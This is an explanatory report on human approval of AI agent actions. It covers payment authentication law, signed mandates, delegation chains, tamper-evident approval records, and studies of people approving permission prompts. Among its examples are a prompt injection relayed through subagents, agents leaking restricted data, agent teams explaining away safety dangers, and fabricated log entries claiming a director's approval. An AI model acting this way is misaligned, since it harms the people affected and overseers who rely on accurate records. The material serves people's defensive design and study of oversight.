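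European banks have used exact approvals for years under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which governs how customers confirm electronic payments. When a payment needs strong authentication, the customer provides two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, to generate a code. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept it only once.

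The same principle applies to batches. Malta's central bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether a code for a batch must be linked to every payee's account number, since a file may list thousands. According to the EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, it must, and adding, changing or deleting a single account number invalidates the code. One approval can therefore be exact and still cover many payments, though probably no one reads thousands of account numbers before confirming.

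The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication in some cases, and these exemptions resemble standing rules with built-in limits:

| Exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless payments in shops | At most €50 each, and either no more than €150 in earlier payments or no more than five in a row since the last strong authentication |
| Small online payments | At most €30 each, and either no more than €100 in earlier payments or no more than five in a row since the last strong authentication |
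| Trusted payees | Strong authentication whenever the customer creates or changes the list |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and payee, with strong authentication when the customer sets up, changes or first starts the series |

An "always allow" rule for an agent could work in the same way. The analyst might let the agent send this customer up to five routine emails in a row without asking, but would have to confirm again before the sixth. Changing the rule would always need a new approval.

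The European Union is replacing the law behind these rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026. Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected it to apply from the first half of 2028, but assumed formal adoption in the spring of 2026, so the second half of 2028 now looks like the earliest possible date.

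### Signed mandates for shopping agents

A code linked to the amount and payee doesn't show what the customer is buying. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that information. Google announced AP2 in 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now developing it further. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A hash links both mandates to one checkout that the merchant has already signed.

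If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve it. The approval screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved. If the user is absent, they sign an *open* mandate in advance, which contains conditions instead of a finished purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". When the agent finds a match, it signs a *closed* mandate for that checkout and presents both mandates so the merchant can check the purchase against the user's conditions.

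An open mandate covers most of the nine dimensions. It names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use the mandate, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. To prevent one open mandate from paying for several purchases, AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting it again unless the previous attempt was rejected. AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it elsewhere treats agents as potential attackers. A reservation held by the payment provider would be a firmer safeguard.

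Ordinary code must also be able to check the conditions. In the documentation's other example, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but someone has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of seating areas before the user signs. A merchant who finds a request too vague can require the user to come back and confirm.

### How exact an approval should be

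Exact approvals mean more prompts, which people may stop reading. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions before anyone sees them, based on whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules then block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides only the rest. The system will block safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but overly fine categories take a lot of work to keep up to date.

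Muruaga turns this into a score. Each action gets a value between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is (*ρ*), how much it could affect (*b*) and how sensitive its data is (*s*), and it needs an exact, single-use approval if

*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*s* > *θ*

where the weights *w* and the threshold *θ* are for the company to set. Suppose the three weights are equal and the threshold is 0.5. Drafting the offer might get 0, 0.1 and 0.5, an average of 0.2, so the agent can go ahead. Sending the usage records to the pricing service might get 1, 0.3 and 0.8, an average of 0.7, so the agent has to ask.

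A weighted average can be low even when one of the three problems is serious. For example, permanently deleting a single file that looks unimportant might score 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which averages 0.4, and so go ahead without a prompt. The UT Austin lecture avoids this by sorting actions into tiers. Reading and local edits need no approval, a shared draft needs only a notification, an email or software release needs exact approval from one person, and anything destructive or irreversible needs two people or an emergency procedure.

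With tiers like these, once someone has approved the exploration, the agent could research and draft the renewal without asking for further approval. It would need exact approvals at the end, for the offer and for the usage records if it still plans to send them.

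## Approvals passed from one agent to another

A *lead agent* can split the work on the three-year renewal among *subagents*, which are AI agents with narrower tasks and their own tools. One might calculate the price, another read the customer's file, and a third write and send the email. The analyst and the sales director deal only with the lead agent, so the subagent that sends the offer has to act on an approval it didn't receive directly.

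A *delegation chain* is the series of people and agents through which authority for an action passes. For the email, the chain runs from the analyst to the lead agent, then the mail subagent, and finally the mail tool.

### Authority can narrow but not grow

At each step of a chain, whoever holds authority may pass on all of it or part of it, but never more. If *A*₀ is the analyst's authority and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are what the lead agent, the subagent and the tool receive, then

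*A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

For a renewal at 10% off, the chain could look like this:

| Holder | Authority |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Offer up to 10% off to any customer on the analyst's accounts, and email those customers |
| Lead agent | Prepare and send one renewal offer to this customer, at up to 10% off |
| Mail subagent | Send the finished offer, at $540,000, to the contact on file |
| Mail tool | Deliver one message containing that offer to that address |

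If the lead agent tells the subagent to send an offer at $480,000, a 20% discount, the mail tool can deliver it, but the analyst never had the authority to give that discount and so could not have passed it on. When limits are numerical, the smallest one in the chain applies. If the analyst may give up to 10% but authorizes the lead agent to give only 8%, and the lead agent tells the subagent it may give 20%, the subagent's limit is still 8%, or $48,000.

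The rule needs a qualification. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards group for digital identity, point out that a delegate may add permissions it holds independently. If *I*₁ is what the lead agent holds from other sources, the condition for the next step becomes

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ∪ *I*₁

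where ∪ means the two sets combined. For example, the director might have given the lead agent a standing grant to offer 20% on large renewals. The agent could then pass that on, but the larger discount would rest on the director's authority and not on the analyst's. Combining grants is also risky, because the result can exceed what either person intended.

Bucci and colleagues consider it a mistake to forbid agents from passing on any authority, because people and programs then share credentials to get the work done. Bucci and Lu raise the same concern in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early DIF draft, about systems where authority can only be passed on in full. A subagent that uses the analyst's password gets all of the analyst's access, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted.

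### An approval and a report of an approval

If the lead agent tells the mail subagent "The director approved 20%", the subagent has only a report of the director's approval. That report may be wrong, out of date or about a different offer.

This can happen without any dishonesty, since Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that "unverified" labels can disappear when agents summarise or store messages for one another. To rely on a report, the receiving agent needs:

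- **Evidence from the source**, such as a signed approval or an entry in the company's approval system that the lead agent could not have written itself.
- **The approver's right to decide**, confirmed separately from the approval.
- **A match** between what the director approved and what the subagent is about to do.
- **Permission to pass the step on**, so that this subagent may act on an approval given to the lead agent.
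- **Current status**, showing that the approval is still in force.

Bucci and Lu recommend passing the terms of a delegation along with it. The receiving system should then check whether those terms still apply to the requested action, and refuse the action if it can't determine this.

Some subagents need less proof of approval than this. Bucci and Lu distinguish systems that analyse or recommend from systems that execute, and hold that only the latter exercise authority. On that view, the pricing subagent can calculate a 20% offer based only on a report of approval, because a draft doesn't commit anyone to the offer, but the mail subagent needs the evidence before sending it. This keeps the number of checks manageable, though a subagent still needs separate permission to read confidential records when preparing a draft.

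### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written rules about whose instructions their models should follow. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on its models, and the users of those products.

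Under the January 2026 version, a lead agent should treat what its subagents send back as information, not instructions. If a subagent reports that the director approved 20%, the lead agent should weigh this as evidence, not treat it as an order to send the offer. Operators also can't give users more trust than they have themselves, which is the narrowing rule applied to trust.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers, instructions from users, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool messages, the model's own messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. A subagent's report that arrives as a tool result therefore can't authorize anything by itself. OpenAI also wants its models to stay within an agreed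 scope of autonomy, so a model shouldn't widen its own task because a report suggests it. In a 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that models should follow this chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

Both sets of rules make an agent less likely to act on a relayed claim, but they leave much up to the company that builds the system. In OpenAI's scheme, the application labels each message with its source. If a program passes the lead agent's instructions to a subagent as a user's message, the subagent will give them a user's authority. OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through its API can't determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

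The rankings also sort instructions by type of source, and the analyst and the director are both users, so a model can't apply the 10% limit unless the company supplies the limit and a way to tell the two apart. These documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies say that their models do not always behave as intended.

### Tracing an agent's access back to a person

A company can instead enforce the chain in software outside the model. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a way to do this using *relationship-based access control*, in which permissions follow from recorded relationships. For example, someone may read a document because they belong to the team that owns the folder. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, add agents and delegations to these records. Their rule for reading a document is

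*agent may read* = *active in the right scope* ∧ *delegated by someone who may read*

where a scope is an area of work such as a project or department. Delegations can carry conditions, such as an expiry time, and a limit *K* on how far they travel. With *K* = 0 the lead agent can't pass its authority on, and with *K* = 1 it can pass it to a subagent that can't pass it any further.

Ibrahim and Li prove that if the software lets an agent use a permission, there must be a person for whom three things are true:

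1. The person holds that permission under the company's original rules.
2. An unbroken series of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
3. The agent is active in a scope that covers the document.

The proof depends on keeping agents separate from people in the records. The original rules never mention agents, so an agent can gain a permission only through the added rule, which applies only to chains that start with a person who holds the permission. So if no such person, chain or scope remains, the agent's access ends.

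In one example, a developer, Alice, delegates a task to an agent, Planner. Planner gives one subagent, DocReader, permission to read documents and another, Copilot, permission to change code. DocReader then opens a document containing a hidden instruction to deploy the project's code. DocReader can't do this because it only has permission to read.

This limits the damage, but an attack could still succeed indirectly. DocReader could include the instruction in its summary, and Planner could pass it to Copilot, which has permission to change the code and whose chain leads properly back to Alice. The chain shows that Alice's authority reached Copilot, but not that she wanted this particular change. An exact approval before the push would address that.

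Another gap appears when an agent works for several people. Suppose the lead agent on the renewal also handles deals for the director, who has delegated to it the right to offer a 20% discount. When the analyst asks for that discount, the software looks for someone at the start of a delegation chain who holds that right, and finds the director. The theorem guarantees only that such a person exists, not that this person made the request. Giving the agent a separate identity for each person it serves would help.

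The checks are fast. In the largest test, which used synthetic data with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with about 5 without the agent rules. A delay of that size wouldn't matter in most office work.

### How approvals change along the chain

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) observed the problem of serving the wrong person's request in *EAIR*, where they simulated five kinds of office work, each with ten models. In one, an employee's assistant put a legitimate question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security that could read more than the employee was allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a way to check the employee's permissions but never used it for that purpose. The assistant also rarely withheld the information, passing on 70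 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

The researchers then changed the system so that each request included the employee's permissions. In 20 runs, the employee received no restricted information, and the agents still responded to the task every time. The retest used only one model, but the result fits the theory, since the specialist no longer has to find out whom it is serving.

Another of the simulations closely resembles the renewal. At a meeting, a finance manager leans towards supporting a renewal discount, but the pricing committee hasn't approved it. Agents turn the meeting into a summary, a customer record, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. The first summary got the status of the decision wrong in only 3 of 146 cases, but in 137 it lost the distinction between a tentative view and a settled one. The customer record then misstated the decision in 43 of 150 cases. In 38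 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

A check on the last message alone would therefore come after several records already contain the error. The workflow caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer. This problem was the hardest of the five to fix. After repairs to the workflow, 3 of 20 emails were still wrong, while the other four problems did not recur in 20 runs each.

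Agents can be more likely to accept a false claim when it comes from someone senior. In a simulation, a reviewing agent endorsed a false explanation that blamed an outage on an outside supplier in 20% of runs when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent, compared with 1.7% when it came from an intern. The simulation concerned the cause of an outage, but telling an agent that "the director approved it" may well have a similar effect.

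Ma and colleagues also define two risks that they did not test. One is *false corroboration*, in which the system counts several confirmations from a single source as independent. In their example, procurement, product and finance each file a favourable review based on the same dashboard, and the approval lists three departments in agreement.

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If all three repeat one source that is wrong 10% of the time, they are all wrong in 10% of cases. In the renewal, the customer record, the forecast and the pricing subagent might all show an approved 20% because all three drew on the same meeting summary. The lead agent should trace each confirmation to its source and count those that share a source as one.

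The other untested risk is that an agent acts outside the organisation's recorded *decision rights*, meaning its rules on which role may decide what. For example, a sales agent might edit liability clauses reserved for the legal department, which then receives a clean draft with no marked changes. An agent can also skip a step the rules require, for instance if the lead agent never sends the 20% discount to the director. A chain of delegations wouldn't reveal that omission, because it contains only the steps the agents took.

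### When no agent checks the whole

Narrow grants can make such omissions more likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no solution could do both. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

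With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, and when they noticed a danger, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

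To test this explanation, the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, this reduced the average advantage of single agents from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the link was much weaker and held consistently for only one model. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

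Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviews focused on safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to fix any part of the system, raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15 points, and the two measures together raised it by 32.

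The renewal team has the same weakness. The pricing subagent can calculate 20% correctly and the mail subagent can deliver the offer, but neither has to check whether the company allows the offer. One agent should therefore be responsible for checking the complete offer against the company's rules and holding it if something is missing. This doesn't break the narrowing rule, because an agent can have the power to stop an offer without any right to approve it.

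### When the person behind the chain can't step in

Agents may continue to act on an approval long after the person who gave it has stopped paying attention. Bucci and colleagues observe that a delegation chain carries permissions but usually not their purpose. For example, if a subagent has permission to send renewal reminders until Friday and the customer declines the renewal on Tuesday, the permission is still valid even though the reminders are no longer needed. They call this *ghost execution*.

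A harder case is when the person can no longer redirect the agents or revoke the approval. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check this before each action, and they distinguish five conditions that the person may be in:

| The person's condition | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue within what the person has already approved |
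| Impaired | Take only actions approved in advance for this situation, and hold any new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Answer to someone the person chose in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Answer to a legally designated representative, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

The check applies to every person in the chain, not only the first. The agents can send an offer the director has already approved while the director is on a flight, but if the director has had a stroke, someone else needs the power to stop the agents.

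The distinction makes sense, but detecting the person's condition is difficult. Bucci and colleagues would infer it from signs such as presence, responsiveness and changes in a person's usual behaviour. An employer would have to monitor its staff closely, and a false finding of impairment would stop a healthy person from giving instructions. A sensible version would at least still accept an instruction to stop from someone found to be impaired. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question who should have the authority to decide whether someone is impaired.

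Much of this is simpler for a company than for a private individual, because the right to approve a 20% discount belongs to the director's role. The lead agent only needs the name of the director's deputy before work begins. If the agents can reach neither of them and can't confirm that the approval still stands, Bucci and colleagues' default is to refuse to act. They make exceptions for cases such as emergencies where stopping would do more harm, but a renewal offer can usually wait.

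## What the record of an approval has to show

Suppose the customer signs the three-year renewal, and in June the finance team asks why it is bringing in $120,000 less than the list price. The only trace of the decision is a log entry that reads "Plan approved". An *approval record*, the stored evidence of an approval, should also show the approval's *provenance*, meaning who gave it, in what role, on what evidence and for which version of the plan. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) says that a log entry like "Alice approved" is not enough because it doesn't identify what Alice approved or which version of the rules applied.

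### Eight questions a reviewer will ask

The fields of a better record follow from what the finance team would need to know:

| Question | Why it matters | Entry for the analyst's click |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Someone has to answer for the decision | The analyst, signed in under their own name |
| In what role? | People change jobs, and limits usually belong to roles | Sales analyst on this account |
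| **Under which source of authority?** | **An approval is valid only within the approver's right to decide** | **Discount rules for analysts: up to 10%. This plan: 20%** |
| Which version of the plan? | The agent may have revised it since | Version 2: three years, 20% off, $480,000 in total |
| What evidence did the approver see? | The approver may not have seen a fact that mattered | The plan and its five assumptions, but not the discount rules |
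| Which policy applied? | The company may have changed its limits since | The discount rules in force that Monday |
| What did the approver change? | This separates the approver's choices from the agent's | Nothing |
| When does the approval expire? | The facts behind it may change | Friday at 6 p.m. |

The row in bold is the only one that exposes the analyst's missing authority.

The authority field needs an entry for each decision in the plan. The analyst's authority over the term, the contact and the timing comes from being responsible for the account. No rule lets the analyst release customer data, so the field stays blank for the usage records, and a blank should count as missing authority.

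Software should fill in the field, because the agent may simply write "approved by sales". The software should look up the rule, or the message in which someone delegated the decision. If the director did tell analysts to stop asking about 20% discounts, the record should include that dated message.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design handles two of the other fields well. For the evidence, it stores a fixed snapshot of what the reviewer saw, along with the version of the software that displayed it. A link to a live customer file would be much weaker, since the file could be quite different by June. The snapshot still can't capture anything the approver learned elsewhere, such as on a phone call.

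When an approver changes a plan, the record includes digests of the draft, the edit and the result. If a director cuts the discount in a $480,000 draft offer to 15%, for example, the record identifies that draft, the edit and the resulting $510,000 offer, which is the only version that may go to the customer.

Reusing an old approval creates a new record that points back to the original decision, and a reused approval can't serve as the source for another reuse. An agent that found "20% discount confirmed" in its notes would have to trace it to the original approval and show that the circumstances still match.

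To test the design, the researchers replayed 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing assistance. The replay reproduced the stored digests wherever the data included them. But none of the data included proof of a reviewer's credentials, so the test doesn't show whether the design would catch an approver without them. The researchers also didn't compare the design with an approval system in use.

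### The rules for signing drug records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic sign-offs since 1997. Its rules, known as Part 11, cover electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as those drug makers keep. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the government's online edition, gives the text as of August 6, 2026. Three of the Part 11 requirements are useful precedents for AI agents.

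- **Meaning.** A signed record must include the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.
- **Link to the record.** Nobody should be able to cut or copy a signature from one record and attach it to another by ordinary means.
- **Authority checks.** The system must ensure that only authorized people can sign a record or perform the operation at hand.

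The analyst might have clicked "approve" to mean "I've checked this draft". With separate buttons for "reviewed" and "approved for sending", the company would know which one the analyst meant.

Part 11 also requires that each signature be unique to one person and used only by that person. An agent that clicked "approve" with the analyst's login would seem to break that rule. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures, and audit trails in which later changes don't hide earlier entries.

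A sales system could meet Part 11's requirement for an authority check by treating every analyst as authorized to sign quotes, without ever comparing the discount with the limit. Part 11 also doesn't require a signed record to include the source of the signer's authority, the evidence they saw or an expiry date, so a company that copied it for agent approvals would need to add those fields.

### How signatures and chained logs work

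A *digital signature* uses a pair of matching keys: a secret key that the approver keeps, perhaps inside a phone, and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the record, and signs it with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching secret key was used to sign this exact record. If someone later changes $480,000 to $510,000 in the record, the check fails.

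A signature protects one record, while a *chained log* protects a sequence of them. Each new entry *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *Hash*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ | *r*ᵢ)

Suppose entry 1 is the draft, entry 2 the approval and entry 3 the email. Editing entry 2 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one built into entry 3. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) states that altering a past record invalidates the later entries.

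The log's operator could get round this by editing entry 2 and recomputing every later hash. The usual defence is to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, so that a rewritten log will not match the outsider's copy. The operator can still tamper with entries made since the outsider last received a hash, and hashing cannot reveal that an event was never logged.

### Three proposed formats

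*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) describes an architecture for agents that work with maps and other geographic data. When its policy requires a person's authorization, the system stores a short human record of the decision.

The second format is a signed mandate. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A person signs a mandate that lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each and how long the permission lasts. Calls within those limits either run automatically or wait for a person to confirm them. The program records every decision in a chained log. Racioppi modelled the design on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, so that lawyers would recognise it.

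The third is the *authorization receipt*. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a design in which the approver signs one exact action with a key that the operator of the approval service doesn't hold. The receipt combines the signature with the action, the policy and proof that the log contains it. Approvers also sign refusals.

| Question | ANASSA's human record | Signed mandate and log | Authorization receipt |
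|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved, and in what role? | Identity or role | Signer of the mandate | Identifier tied to a key, with roles in a directory |
| Source of authority | Not listed | Chain of mandates back to the first signer | Policy that selects the approvers |
| Plan version | Revision of the task plan | The exact tool call | The exact action |
| Evidence shown | Evidence viewed | Not listed | Optional digest of what the screen displayed |
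| Policy | In a separate record | Version of the mandate | Digest of the exact policy version |
| Changes | Optional modification | Not listed | A changed action needs a new approval |
| Expiry | Not listed | Start and end dates | Start and end times |

ANASSA's record would contain the analyst's role but not the limit, which the finance team would have to look up. The mandate system checks that each agent passes on no more authority than it received, but this check starts from whoever signed first. If the analyst signs a mandate for 20% discounts, every later check passes. To prevent this, the company would have to require the director to sign the first mandate. The log fields that Racioppi lists also omit the name of the person who confirms an individual call.

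The receipt comes closest to catching the problem. If the policy requires the director to approve discounts above 10%, the software rejects the analyst's signature even though it is genuine. Schrock also bars whoever initiates an action from approving it, but the AI agent initiated the renewal, so that rule alone wouldn't exclude the analyst.

None of the three has a track record. Papantoniou and Hilton worked through one synthetic example about buildings near a flood, in which the policy appears to have let the analysis proceed without involving a person. If so, even the example did not test the record of a human approval. Racioppi describes a system under construction and a plan for testing it, but gives no results.

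Schrock's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning that someone has submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The IETF's August 2026 status page for the draft lists no publication stream. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has an interest in the proposal's adoption.

Receipts have had the most technical testing. Three programs for checking them, all from the same code repository, agree on a published set of test cases. A fourth, written separately, passed 164 cases in July 2026, but the set has grown since. Mathematical models of the protocol rule out self-approval and the reuse of a spent approval, under stated assumptions. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a later August revision, reports that the software still doesn't check whether someone acting for an approver stays within the approver's authority. That check would matter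 if the director's deputy signed for the renewal. These tests all concern the software, so it isn't known how the receipts would work in an office.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the company claims that the director approved every March offer with a discount above 10%, and gives an auditor the sales agent's log as proof. The sales team runs the agent and its log. Consider two possible histories:

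| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The director approves the 20% offer | Nobody asks the director |
| Monday, 10:02 | The log receives the entry "Director approved 20%" | The log receives the entry "Director approved 20%" |
| Monday, 10:05 | The offer goes out | The offer goes out |

Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no reliable rule can confirm such a claim from such a log. The argument has three steps:

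1. The auditor's rule depends only on the records, so it gives the same verdict in both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1.
3. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

Signing the log doesn't show whether an entry is true, because the sales team can sign the same entry either way. Chaining the entries doesn't show this either, because it only reveals later changes and the false entry was there from the start.

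An independent recorder makes it possible to tell the two histories apart. Suppose the director has to approve offers through a system that another department runs and the sales team can't alter. That system has an entry in history 1 and none in history 2. The entry must include the price and the recipient, because "director approved the renewal" would also fit a 10% offer.

An approval's absence from the independent log proves something only if the log is complete. If the log lost an hour of data during a move to a new server, the missing approval might have been in that hour, and the verdict is again "undecidable". To support the claim for the whole of March, the auditor also needs a list of offers from a source other than the agent, such as the log of a mail server that every outgoing email must pass through.

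Yue Zhao and colleagues illustrate these points with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window records a confirmation under a user's name, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the permissions its policy requires, has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete, this single email contradicts the firm's claim. In another example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so nobody can yet tell whether it broke the policy.

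Yue Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a chained log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

The proof requires a rule that is never wrong, but real auditors accept some risk of error. A log that the team keeps itself is still some evidence, especially if the team had no reason to falsify it. The sales team does have a reason, because without the director's approval it has broken the discount rules.

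The proof also assumes that the independent system is accurate and that an approval from the director's account came from the director. If the agent can log in as the director, the second log will be wrong too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example of an approval record signed by the person, the component that keeps the history and a separate evidence controller. The extra signatures add little assurance if the same administrator holds all three keys.

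### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular content. A directory that the company maintains links the key to the director. Schrock warns that a service operator who controls this directory could register its own key under the director's name and produce valid signatures without the director's involvement. Schrock therefore wants the company to control the directory.

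The time of signing can also be uncertain. Someone who steals the director's key in May can sign an approval and date it March. Without an outside timestamp or an earlier copy of the log, nobody can distinguish it from a real March approval.

A genuine signature doesn't prove that the approver saw what they signed. The screen might show a 10% discount while the signed data contains 20%, and Schrock considers this kind of mismatch the gravest risk in the design. Schrock would build the display from the signed data and, for the largest decisions, also show the amount and recipient on a second screen that the approval service doesn't control.

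A director who sees the correct figure may still misunderstand the deal or decide poorly. Racioppi makes the same point about mandates, which limit an agent's authority but can't supply judgement. The signature also doesn't show whether the signer had the right to decide, because the analyst's signature would verify even without that right.

### Privacy and cost

A full snapshot of what the approver saw may contain the customer's prices, contacts and usage records, and the company may have to keep it for years. Racioppi's log stores hashes in place of sensitive values, so the company can later prove that a document is the original without keeping its contents in the log. This also makes personal details easier to delete, because removing them from the log's chain would break it.

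Hashing has two drawbacks. First, people can work out the original value from its hash if there are few possibilities. There are only about a hundred whole-number discounts, so anyone could hash them all and find the match, unless the software mixes in a secret random value first. Second, a hash can be used to check a copy of a document but not to recreate it. If the company deletes every copy of the plan, the finance team can no longer find out whether the analyst could see the 20%.

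Free-text explanations are another risk. An agent's note about why it needs approval can include details of a negotiation, and the note stays in a record designed to last. Schrock prefers short codes such as "authority_gap", which means the action needs authority the agent never had. That code would suit a request to the director about the 20%.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that access to the record also depend on who is asking. Auditors would see the policy versions, the permissions and any overrides. The customer would see only the action that affected it, the claimed basis for that action, who is responsible and what remedy it has. In the renewal, the customer could learn why its usage records went to the pricing service without seeing the company's discount rules.

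Keeping records for years also costs money. A companion draft, *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026), gives five or six years as typical legal retention periods and points out that the cryptographic methods used for a signature may weaken before those periods end. The company would then have to protect its old records again with newer methods.

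The delay that record-keeping would add to an agent's work is mostly unmeasured. Racioppi's target is a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time for 95% of automatic decisions. A strict system can also stop the work when its record-keeping fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a service that refuses to decide on an agent's action if it can't record the decision. Stopping seems acceptable for a $120,000 discount, because the offer can wait an hour. It would be excessive for reading the price list, where an ordinary log entry is enough.

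## How carefully people review what they approve

Even a complete approval record can't show whether the analyst read the renewal plan before approving it. The evidence on how carefully people review comes from usage data and experiments, and most of it is about programmers.

### What Claude Code's users approve

The largest set of figures is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts. Users approved 97% of those prompts, which each cover a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

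The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people review carelessly. Most commands that a programming agent proposes are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it.

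Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

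### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check:

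| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

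Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Separate data largely addresses the second problem. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees.

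The decline over a session may be due to fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

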